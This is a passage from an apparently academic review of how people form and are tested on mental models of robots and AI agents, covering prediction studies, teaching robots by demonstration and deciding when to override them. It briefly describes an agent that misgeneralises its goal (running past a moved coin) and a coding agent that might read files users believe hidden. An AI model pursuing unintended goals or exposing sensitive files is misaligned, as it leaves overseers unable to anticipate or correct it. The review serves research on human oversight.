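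If the rating falls, part of the change may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap in people's knowledge of the robot. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining one thing can also expose people's illusion of understanding something unrelated.

People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts. This suggests that their certainty about a robot's next move, a single fact they may have observed, may be more trustworthy than their certainty about how it chooses its moves. But the Ms. Pacman results show that people can still misjudge their answers when asked about them one at a time, especially if they never find out whether they were right.

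### Checking a belief against the agent's behaviour

The nursing staff had few chances to learn that they were wrong about how the robot worked. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) studied people who could look for evidence against their own ideas. The ASQ-IT system finds video clips in which an agent's behavior matches a description, such as a simulated car starting in lane 1 behind another car and finishing in lane 4.

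Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to work out what was wrong with such a car. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then began trying to collide with other cars. Participants watched two videos of the fault, suggested what triggered it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then tested their ideas and gave a final answer with a new rating. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important.

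One ASQ-IT user thought the trigger was being above another car, either only in lane 2 or in any lane. They rated their confidence at 5 because they had seen only two videos. They requested clips of the car above another in lane 2, above another with no lane specified, and in lane 2 without being above another. Only the combination of being in lane 2 and being above another car fitted what they saw. They gave the correct answer and raised their confidence to 6.

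According to Amitai and colleagues, six of the eight ASQ-IT users adjusted their confidence justifiably. Two became more confident after finding the right trigger, and four became less confident because they had to revise their ideas or realised they hadn't found the exact answer. Of the other two, one had already recognised the correct trigger and kept the same rating. The other became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

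Four of the five people who watched the selected clips also adjusted their confidence sensibly, so the study provides no evidence that requesting clips improves calibration. ASQ-IT users lost confidence when they saw something that contradicted their idea, while three people in the other group did so because they couldn't find the clips they needed to test theirs. One said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour would not help, "because I need to refute".

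Lower confidence did not always come with a better answer. Three of the five people who watched the selected clips rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general one that was only partly right. Their average score for identifying the trigger fell from 2.0 to 1.4 out of 3, while the ASQ-IT users' average rose from 1.0 to 1.9.

The groups were very small, and the researchers themselves judged which changes in confidence were justifiable. Amitai and colleagues advise taking the confidence results "with a grain of salt" because people differ so much in how confident they tend to be.

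## Does a correct prediction show a correct mental model?

A person can predict a robot correctly, and be sure of the prediction, for the wrong reason. Researchers who use prediction tests to measure mental models rely on an argument with three steps:

1. The person predicts the robot well.
2. They must therefore have a mental model that produces these predictions.
3. That model must therefore resemble the robot's policy or its goal.

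Hoffman and colleagues regard the link between good performance and a good mental model as a hypothesis "not to be taken for granted". A person can score well without much of a model through luck, by remembering a particular run, or because one answer is correct more often than the others. Careful questions and baselines deal with most of these problems. It is harder to show that a person's model resembles the robot, because very different models can lead to the same answers.

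### Predicting a social media feed

The largest study to compare people's predictions with their mental models was about social media. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people to work out how an algorithm ranked political posts. The study used 25 algorithms, with about 50 people assigned to each.

Participants saw at least 12 posts, half from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and half from the bottom eighth. Nobody told them what the algorithm was doing. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, first in ten practice questions with feedback and then in 30 test questions without it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

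Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- *Available*: the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. People notice likes, which appear on every post, but few would think of counting commas.
- *Compact*: people can treat the ranking as a single idea. One algorithm favoured good writing in some posts and bad writing in others, depending on how many likes they had, so no single idea covered it.
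- *Aligned*: the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. The researchers deliberately broke this condition in some cases by adding random noise, for example to the number of likes.

Five of the algorithms met all three conditions, and people predicted them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the other 20. People predicted even the hardest of the five correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest of the others. The amount of computation mattered much less. For example, people did well with a neural network's ratings of how toxic a post was, but badly with a simple count of words such as "I" and "me".

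Part of the difference follows from the design. Even people who knew that an algorithm ranked posts by likes would have made mistakes once the researchers added random noise, which nobody can predict. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and they describe some of the algorithms as contrived. The experiment is strong evidence that the three conditions together make prediction easier, but weaker evidence that nothing else matters, since all 25 algorithms ranked the same kind of post.

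### High scores with the wrong model

After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two of the researchers rated how well each description matched the real algorithm. People whose descriptions matched completely had predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, compared with 90% for a strong match and 55% for no match.

These figures show that people with the right model usually predict well, but to infer a person's model from their score, we need to know how often people who predict well have the right model. About 8% of participants, or 100 people, got at least 80% of the answers right even though their model matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Only 133 people had a strong or complete match, so even if all of them scored at least 80%, about 43% of the high scorers would have had a poor model.

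The exact share of high scorers who had a poor model is uncertain because the paper's figures do not quite agree. It reports that 61% of the people who saw the five predictable algorithms had a good match, but its counts imply about 50%. If 61% is correct, at least 38% of the high scorers had a poor model.

Luck cannot explain these scores. Someone guessing on every pair of posts would get at least 24 out of 30 right about 0.07% of the time, so we would expect about one such score among 1,250 people. The main reason for the high scores is that features of the posts were correlated. In the pairs used to test the ranking by likes, comparing replies, retweets or views would have given exactly the same answers as comparing likes. For the ranking by writing quality, choosing the less toxic post would have been right 85% of the time.

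Some of the successful rules used features that the algorithm ignored. One person put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two others got near-perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although the algorithm counted first-person pronouns. That rule happened to work for this collection of posts and would probably fail on another.

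The test questions made such successes more likely. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so posts with very many likes appeared next to posts with very few. The test left out close cases, such as a post with 40 likes and 10 retweets paired with one with 38 likes and 12 retweets. Such a pair would distinguish a person who compares likes from a person who compares retweets.

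Some people also had no definite mental model behind their predictions. More than 50 described adding features after they got practice questions wrong. One came to believe that the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such a description gives no way to tell which post should come first when the features favor different posts, so it is hard to disprove and not much use for prediction.

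### From feeds to robots

Predicting a feed takes one comparison, and the answer to one question does not affect the next. A person may have to imagine a series of moves to predict a robot's destination.

Misalignment may also be less evenly distributed in a robot than in the feed algorithms, where the noise was spread evenly over the posts. A robot that has learned its task imperfectly may behave well on most of the grid and get stuck in one corner. Popowski and colleagues found that people tolerated errors and often kept using models that were right only about 70% of the time. A robot's errors might all occur in the one place where someone needs to step in.

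The conditions in Popowski and colleagues' theory suggest an explanation for the gap between the two tests in the paired study. "It goes to the preferred goal" is a single idea that comes readily to mind, and it is true of a well-trained robot. The arrows on individual cells may not reduce to a single idea, especially where moves are tied. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Popowski and colleagues say their theory needs testing outside social media.

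### Different rewards, same behaviour

The feed algorithms' features usually occurred together, but not always. The problem is worse with goals, because two different goals can lead to identical behaviour in every state a robot encounters. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions make any given policy optimal. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because no action is better than any other.

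Suppose a robot moves left or right in a corridor of five cells. The rightmost cell has a charger, and a run ends when the robot reaches it. The robot always moves right. Three people watch it and form different beliefs about its reward function. The table shows what each belief implies for a robot that starts in the second cell and plans the best route for the corridor it is in.

| What the person thinks the reward is | Original corridor | Charger moved to the left-hand end | Hole at the left-hand end that also finishes the run |
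|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for reaching the charger | Right | Left | Right |
| Minus 1 point for every step until the run finishes | Right | Left | Left |
| 1 point for reaching the right-hand end | Right | Right | Right |

In the original corridor, all three people will predict every next move and destination correctly, so more questions about it won't distinguish them. Moving the charger would show whether a person thinks the robot's goal is the charger or the end of the corridor. Adding the hole would identify the person who thinks the robot is only trying to finish quickly, because that person would predict that it falls in. The hole is one step away and the charger is three, so a robot that loses a point for every step would do best to choose the hole.

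The grid robots in the paired study had the same difficulty, because many reward functions fitted their teachers' paths. A teacher who then watches the robot to infer what it has learned has equally ambiguous evidence.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how a trained agent's behaviour can conceal such an ambiguity. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still got past the obstacles skilfully, so the new levels had not simply confused it. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

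In the training levels, the coin is at the end, so an agent that goes for the coin looks the same as one that runs to the end. Suppose the agent is actually running to the end, and a researcher asks people to predict its destination on 20 such levels. People will get all 20 right whether they believe it is going for the coin or for the end. If the researcher moves the coin in two of the levels, a person who believes the agent is going for the coin will still score 90%. That score will suggest excellent understanding unless the researcher reports the two changed levels separately.

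Asking people to identify the agent's goal can be even more misleading, because the answer scored as correct would be collecting the coin. Someone who said that the agent is running to the end of the level would be marked wrong, although they would predict its behavior better once the coin had moved. Researchers who want to know whether people can foresee what the agent will do should therefore also ask them to predict the end state in changed levels.

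The meaning of a correct prediction also depends on what people have seen the agent do. If they have watched it only on ordinary levels, they have no evidence about what it will do when the coin is elsewhere, and the best they can do is recognise this and give a low certainty rating. A confident correct answer might mean that they guessed the right goal and never considered the alternative.

For the grid robot, the useful test cells are those where likely beliefs lead to different predictions. If the move budget is seven, a robot that has learned the budget rule and one that always goes to the preferred goal will both finish there from a cell six moves away. From a cell eight moves away, only the robot that ignores the budget will. Choosing cells at random may produce very few cases like the second, so the researcher should list the mistakes a teacher might make and find cells where each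 mistake leads to a wrong answer.

### Good models and wrong predictions

A wrong prediction doesn't prove that a person's mental model is wrong, either. In the feed study, people who had found the right model applied it with 97.5% accuracy, but each question required only one comparison. A person who knew every arrow on a grid but had an independent 2.5% chance of error on each move would follow a 12-move route without a mistake only about 74% of the time (0.975¹² ≈ 0.74). Overload may also have hurt people's predictions in the tank game. When the robot has several equally good moves, even a person who knows its exact goal can predict the wrong one.

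A researcher could measure how much of the error comes from applying a mental model by giving some participants a map of the arrows, so that they know the policy and only have to follow it. If they predicted 90% of destinations correctly, it would be unreasonable to blame misunderstanding for the last ten percentage points of error among people who took the test from memory. The map would not help measure the effect of tied moves, because it shows which one the robot takes.

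### Predicting the robot by imagining oneself

People can also predict well by asking themselves what they would do in the robot's place. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, people who form a mental model of an AI system they work with imagine doing the work as if they were the system.

Assuming that a robot will do what you would do works well if the robot behaves sensibly. Suppose that in 16 of 20 test cells, the robot makes the same move a participant would have made. The participant can score 80% by always predicting their own move, without using any knowledge of the robot. Only the other four cells can show whether they know how the robot's moves differ from their own.

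In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) found signs of such projection when people watched agents learn. One observer thought that an agent crossing a frozen lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward function had no term for safety. The belief could still have produced good predictions. In the standard version of this game, falling through the ice ends the run without a reward, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also learns to avoid the holes. The belief would lead to wrong predictions only if a riskier route became worth taking.

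The same habit may lie behind people's preference for sensible goals in the Ms. Pacman survey.

Projection is more reasonable when the robot has learned from the person who is predicting it, as in the paired study.

To measure how much people project their own choices onto the robot, a researcher could ask "What would you do here?" and "What will the robot do?" about each cell, in separate parts of the session. The researcher should report results separately for cells where the person's own choice differs from the robot's. If the choices match in 16 of 20 cells, a person who predicts the robot correctly in only those 16 is probably predicting what they would do themselves.

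### Asking people what they think

Predictions don't reveal people's reasons, so a researcher may want to ask for those too. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a research workshop proposal, divides the methods for studying mental models into four families. In the first, the researcher leads with interviews or written questions. In the second, participants lead by thinking aloud or by teaching the researcher how the system works. The third uses structured judgements, such as prediction tests, and the fourth uses things that people make, such as drawings.

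The table applies some of these methods to the grid robot. The advantages and difficulties come mainly from Hoffman and colleagues.

| Method | What the researcher might ask | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | "Tell me what you are thinking as you watch." | Gives rich detail | Takes a long time to transcribe and analyse |
| Structured interview | "Why do you think it turned back there?" | Can follow up a particular belief | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
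| Choosing a description | "Which of these accounts is closest to your own?" | Quick | People overestimate how well they understand |
| Finding faults | "What is wrong with this account of the robot?" | Can expose beliefs that are too simple | Someone has to build in the faults |
| Drawing | "Draw the robot's route from each side." | Can show the whole model | Takes time to make |
| Prediction test | "Where will it finish from here?" | Quick | Needs a good reason for choosing each case |

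Drawing suits the grid robot particularly well. A researcher could give people an empty grid and ask them to draw an arrow in every cell. The arrows would show where people think the robot switches goals, and the researcher could still mark each one right or wrong.

Hilpert and colleagues used free description, first in interviews with nine people and then in an online questionnaire with 34. The interviewees watched a learning agent and said what they thought was happening. Their remarks fell into four main themes: the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

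For the questionnaire, the researchers replaced the humanlike figure on the lake with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. People watched three videos of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and answered questions about the four themes. They gave 816 answers, apparently the same ones that *Grounding Insight* later examined.

Some answers included beliefs that a test of moves and destinations would probably miss. Some people thought that a robot had no goal yet. Others thought that it was mapping the room, learning what counted as furniture or dividing the room into quadrants. By the last videos, people rarely mentioned a lack of knowledge, so they were revising their accounts as the robots improved.

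Hilpert and colleagues' questions may have influenced the answers. In the interviews, they asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which, as they acknowledge, invites people to talk about the agent as if it were a person. The later questionnaire avoided the word but still asked what goals and knowledge people thought the robot had. Some people answered that it had none, but others who had never thought of the robot as having goals might have invented one to answer the question. The study also did not ask people to predict anything, so we cannot tell which of these beliefs would have affected their predictions.

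People may also know more than they can put into words. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) compared how well people did a task with how well they answered written questions about it afterwards. People who performed better tended to answer specific questions worse. Hoffman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or wrong understanding of it. Other researchers have questioned whether these negative correlations show that people learned the skill and the facts in separate ways.

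Some of the 100 high scorers in the feed study who gave poor descriptions may have had better mental models than they managed to write down. For example, a person who wrote that the ranking depended on "engagement" might have been comparing likes. This explanation is less plausible for the two people who relied on the age of the posts, because they stated a definite but incorrect rule.

A researcher can also infer beliefs from what people do when nobody is questioning them. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) proposes inferring them from records of how people play games with an AI, in addition to what they say. A teacher who keeps giving the grid robot demonstrations from one corner probably thinks the robot fails there. But they might just find that corner convenient, so this evidence needs interpretation too.

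Sanchez and colleagues argue that results from different methods are hard to compare because each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is. In prediction tests, it is whatever produces the answers, while interviews rely on people being able to express it. Someone who predicts well but explains badly will seem to have a good model in a prediction test and a poor one in an interview, and neither method is necessarily faulty.

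*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, distinguishes *functional* models, which concern how a system behaves, from *structural* ones, which concern how it works inside. Some studies also dealt with models based on analogy or human qualities. Prediction tests are evidence mainly about functional models. The review also found that the kind of system and the habits of a research community influenced the choice of method more than theory did.

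Hoffman and colleagues suggest studying the mental models of 10 to 12 participants in detail and checking whether the people with better models also perform better. If they do, later studies could measure performance alone. The check is sensible, but with only 12 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be statistically significant, so the researcher could easily miss a moderate relationship. Even a strong correlation would apply only to similar questions. On ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, people with the wrong idea of the agent's goal would do as well as anyone else.

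### How accurate a model do users need?

Popowski and colleagues would say that much of this is more than we should expect of users. A person can work a refrigerator's controls without understanding how it moves heat, and can predict how objects fall without knowing general relativity. They argue that researchers should judge a mental model by how well it serves its particular task.

Users do not always need to know how a system works inside. The participants who predicted the toxicity ranking did not need to know anything about the neural network behind it. Similarly, a person who has to keep out of the grid robot's way needs to know where it will go, and the numbers in its reward function would not help. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, confusing the goal of reaching the coin with the goal of reaching the end does a spectator no harm.

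The reply is less convincing as a defence of tests that include only familiar situations. Popowski and colleagues themselves say a mental model must let people work out what would happen if the inputs were different. They also say that detecting errors often takes some understanding of a system's internals, and that users' needs vary. Someone who browses a feed for entertainment may need only a rough idea of how the algorithm treats inappropriate content, while someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery may need to know exactly which content it counts as inappropriate.

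Sanchez and colleagues give an example in which a person's mental model could predict well until it fails badly. Programmers often keep a list of files that their version-control software should ignore, and some of these files may contain sensitive data. A user might believe that an AI coding agent cannot read the listed files. This belief could fit everything they have seen the agent do, and they might predict its changes to their code very well. But if the agent can read those files, the user may unknowingly send the sensitive data to another company.

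To decide whether a prediction score is good enough, a researcher has to say what the person will use their mental model for and in which situations.

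## Does predicting a robot well help people teach it or decide when to rely on it?

People usually predict what a robot will do because they have to act on the prediction. A teacher has to decide where another demonstration would help, and a supervisor has to decide when to step in. Huang gives the example of a safety driver in an autonomous car. The driver may not take control in time if they wrongly expect the car to handle a dangerous situation, and may take control unnecessarily if unusual but safe driving surprises them.

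There is little direct evidence that people who predict a robot well are also better at teaching or supervising it, because most studies measured either people's predictions or how well they did the job. It still seems reasonable to expect a link, since both drivers predicted the car badly.

### Knowing where the robot fails

Suppose the grid robot reaches a goal from everywhere except the top left corner. A teacher who knows this will start the next demonstration there. A teacher who thinks the robot already works everywhere will stop teaching, and one who thinks it fails on the right will demonstrate something it can already do.

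Aran Sena and Matthew Howard built this reasoning into a model of teaching in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*. The teacher estimates what the robot can do from the runs they have seen and their earlier beliefs, then chooses a demonstration to fill the gaps. Teachers who overestimate the robot leave gaps, and those who underestimate it give redundant demonstrations. The model's measure of success is

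teaching efficiency = share of situations in which the robot succeeds / number of demonstrations

If three demonstrations produce a robot that succeeds from 60% of its starting points, the efficiency is 20%.

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a small robot arm to reach the goal of a flat maze from anywhere in a start zone, by guiding the arm by hand. Each person taught once without feedback, once with a map of the paths the robot would take from 140 starting points, and once with the map and some rules about where to demonstrate next. The map showed successful paths in green and failures in red.

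Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the map and 14% with the map and rules. Sena and Howard call the increase from 7.6% to 13.4% an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, so the improvement is 76%. Practice may account for some of this improvement, since they do not mention varying the order of the conditions.

Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, as the model predicts for teachers who overestimate the robot. But with the map, a teacher could find a cluster of red paths and start there without predicting the robot's behavior or having any mental model of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information about failures improves teaching, but much weaker evidence that a better mental model does.

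In the second experiment, teachers relied more on their mental models because they saw only a few runs and had to infer the rest. Thirty-six workers at a plant-growing site taught a larger arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. Each of the four groups had nine people, who taught the robot in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

| Runs shown during teaching | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Positions left uncovered |
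|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| A repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| The four corners and the centre of the tray | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Positions the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

The last two columns are totals for each group. The teachers who saw runs from across the tray wasted very few demonstrations but left the most positions uncovered. They may have stopped because they thought the robot was ready. They may also have run out of time, since they had to watch five runs of about 25 seconds each after every demonstration.

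If they thought the robot was ready, the sample runs had helped them choose better demonstrations but left them too optimistic about the rest of the tray. The efficiency measure would partly hide this problem, because the robot usually learns most from the first few demonstrations, so anyone who stops early gets a better ratio. A grower who needs the robot to clear the whole tray would care more about the positions the demonstrations didn't cover than about that ratio.

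Neither experiment asked teachers what they expected the robot to do. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied feedback meant to improve the teacher's mental model. The robot shows which action it predicts the teacher will take next, for example by where it looks. In the sorting task, teachers judged the robot's final ability more accurately when they received this feedback. This comes closer to measuring what teachers expected of the robot, although a judgement of overall ability is less specific than a prediction of a move or destination.

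A teacher who knows where the robot fails may also focus too much on those places. In a 12-person study, *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025) compared teaching with and without a display of how far outcomes differed from the robot's own predictions. The display shifted demonstrations away from areas where the robot failed and towards areas where these differences were large. In a follow-up simulation, diverse, widespread demonstrations significantly affected how well the robot learned.

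### Knowing what is wrong

A teacher can see a robot fail and still misunderstand what it needs to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu tested this with twelve people, who taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The teachers knew that the arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both a laptop and people.

The initial demonstrations had not adequately taught the robot one of these preferences. Participants gave further demonstrations, three at a time, in the conditions described earlier: with no guidance, after watching one run of the current policy, and after reading an explanation that named the problem, such as uncertainty about the distance to the laptop. The researchers then scored the learned reward function by how well the paths it rated highest met the true preferences, on a scale from the worst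 test path to the best.

The score rose by 0.021 after the explanation but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's run. The explanation's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant but only about 4% of the scale.

The explanation also changed how the algorithm used the new demonstrations. Because the researchers had told people which preference to concentrate on, the algorithm gave that preference more weight. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even after the explanation. When the researchers applied the weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the algorithm the right assumption about what the teacher was trying to show.

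People who had watched the robot's run often concentrated on the wrong preference. They could presumably have predicted that the robot would take the same path again, though Merker and colleagues did not test this. That prediction would not have told them whether the robot needed to learn about the laptop or the person. The explanation always named the right problem because the researchers had chosen it. A real robot would probably help less if it sometimes misdiagnosed its own problem.

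### Does better prediction cause better teaching?

Gu and colleagues expected explanatory trajectories to improve people's understanding, which would improve their demonstrations and help the robot learn faster. Their feedback group predicted better and taught more efficiently, but the researchers did not test whether the better predictions, or the understanding behind them, caused the better teaching.

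Seeing the trajectories could have improved teaching and prediction separately. For example, a teacher who saw the robot get stuck in a corner might demonstrate from that corner without being any better at predicting what it would do elsewhere. Better teaching could also have produced robots that were easier to predict.

A first step would be to check whether people who did well on the first prediction test gave more useful demonstrations afterwards. The analysis should compare people within the same group and control for how well their robots already worked. With 13 people in a group, a correlation would have to be about 0.55 or higher to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation might arise because some people are better at both tasks, for example because they find it easier to imagine routes on a grid.

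An experiment could ask everyone to teach the same partly trained robot. One group would watch that robot's runs, while the other would watch equally long runs of a different robot, believing they came from the one they were teaching. Everyone would then predict the moves and destinations of the robot they were teaching and choose five demonstrations for it, and a computer would measure how much each set improved the policy. If one group predicted much better but both taught equally well, accurate knowledge of the robot would not be what made people teach well.

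If the first group taught better, the researcher would still need to know whether people used their predictions to teach. Before each demonstration, participants could mark the cells from which they expected the robot to fail. If they then demonstrated from those cells, and the participants whose marks were accurate improved the robot most, that would support the idea that prediction helped them teach.

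### Accepting or overriding an AI's advice

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations that help people predict an AI also help them make decisions with it. A simulated AI judged from pictures of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time.

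In the first experiment, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. For half of the questions, the explanation was four meals the AI classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, again one in each half of the session.

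| Accuracy | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicting the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meal when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test found no difference between the explanations, but people were significantly better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw similar meals. In the prediction experiment, 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar meals, but in the decision experiment, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients.

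Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, but people making their own decisions can ignore it and accept the recommendation. When 11 people thought aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully.

This is good evidence against choosing an explanation by prediction scores alone, especially since the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. It does not rule out that good predictors make better decisions, because different people took part in the two experiments. The prediction scores were also poor. Participants knew the correct answer for every meal, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right.

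People who had the AI's recommendations and explanations made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 46% for people who worked without the AI. But they did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation. To do better than the AI, they would have had to recognise more of its mistakes and reject less of its good advice.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. A person who knows this boundary can decide when to accept a recommendation and when to override it. In the paper's experiments, people learned the boundary better when it was simple, the errors were consistent, and the task had few features, and they then made better decisions with the AI.

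Overall prediction accuracy may not show whether people know when a robot will fail. Suppose a delivery robot would complete 75 of 100 deliveries by itself, and its two supervisors, Anna and Ben, can each complete 60% of deliveries by hand. Anna always expects the robot to succeed. Ben correctly expects all 25 failures, but also expects failure in 25 cases where the robot would have succeeded. Both predict 75 of the 100 outcomes correctly, although only Ben anticipates any of the failures.

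| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct predictions | 75 | 75 |
| Deliveries left to the robot | 100 | 50 |
| Completed by the robot | 75 | 50 |
| Completed by hand | 0 | 30 |
| Total completed | 75 | 80 |

Both people predict the robot equally well, but Ben's mistakes lead to fewer failed deliveries. If he could complete only 40% of deliveries by hand, his total would fall to 70, and he would complete more by leaving them all to the robot. How well people decide when to rely on the robot therefore depends on which of their predictions are wrong and on what they can do instead.

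A designer could also tell people where an AI tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users details of an AI's performance on particular groups of cases. For the grid robot, one such detail might be that it usually gets stuck if it starts on the left.

### Showing the moments that matter

A person who supervises a robot most needs to know how it behaves in critical states, where the choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people these states before they decide whether to use a policy. One of their definitions uses the Q-values described earlier and calls a state critical if

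max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and average are over the possible actions and t is a threshold the researcher chooses. The left side is the policy's own estimate of how much better the best action is than a random one.

A person can compare the list of critical states with their own idea of what matters. Suppose a car's list includes braking for a pedestrian on a crossing, but has no states with a pedestrian elsewhere on the road. A passenger who notices this should be ready to take control when someone steps into the road away from a crossing. If the list shows the car braking hard at an empty crossing, the passenger may decide not to use the car at all.

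In the first study, 72 people judged policies for Pong, a game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. They reacted most strongly when they saw the policy choose the wrong action in a critical state. Omitting states had a much weaker effect, probably because missing states are harder to notice. Almost half of the people still chose to take control in the critical test states, even after seeing the policy act correctly in similar situations.

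The second study compared two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The first policy crashed about once every 700 time steps and the second about once every 640, but the second also failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies. A third saw ten critical states for each, a third saw ten random states, and the rest watched a minute of driving. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in several traffic situations.

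People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other groups showed no significant difference. People who had seen the critical states also tended to rate the better policy as more trustworthy, but not significantly so.

The result suggests that people could tell which of the two policies needed more supervision. Huang and colleagues go further and take it as evidence that critical states help people trust each policy appropriately. But someone could be more cautious with the worse car in every situation without knowing which situations it would mishandle. To test whether people knew this, researchers would have to compare each decision to take control with what the car did next.

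### Which prediction each job needs

None of these studies compares how well action prediction and end-state prediction indicate people's performance in different jobs, so the table is based on reasoning about what each job involves.

| Job | Most useful prediction | Most harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a workspace | The robot's next few movements | Expecting it to move elsewhere |
| Delegating a task | Where it will finish | Expecting success when it will fail |
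| Supervising it | Whether and when it will fail | Noticing too late to intervene |
| Teaching it | Where it fails and what it has learned wrongly | Believing that it is ready |

A person who works beside a robot arm needs to know where it is about to move, even if they don't know which object it will pick up. A test for this job should also cover the timing of each movement, which a question about the next cell on a grid leaves out.

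Someone who leaves a robot to deliver a parcel mainly needs to know whether the parcel will arrive. They can mispredict every turn without harm, as long as all the likely routes are safe. If one of those routes goes past a staircase, they also need to predict which route the robot will take.

A person supervising a robot has to predict a failure early enough to intervene. If the robot moves one cell per second and the person takes three seconds to stop it, they have to foresee a fall at least three moves ahead. Someone who can predict only the next move will be too late, even if they are always right. Predicting the end state gives more warning but may not show when to act, so a better test would be to pause a run at different points and ask people whether the robot will fail within the next few moves. People's certainty also matters, because a supervisor who is confident in a wrong prediction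 may not be watching the robot.

A teacher can benefit from predicting both the robot's destination and its next action. In the corridor described earlier, one wrong arrow in the eighth cell makes the robot fail when it starts in any of the first eight cells. A teacher who can predict only its destinations knows that it needs help from any of these cells. If they demonstrate from the first one, they have to guide the robot along the whole corridor. A teacher who knows about the wrong arrow can start in the eighth cell and show the correction in three moves.
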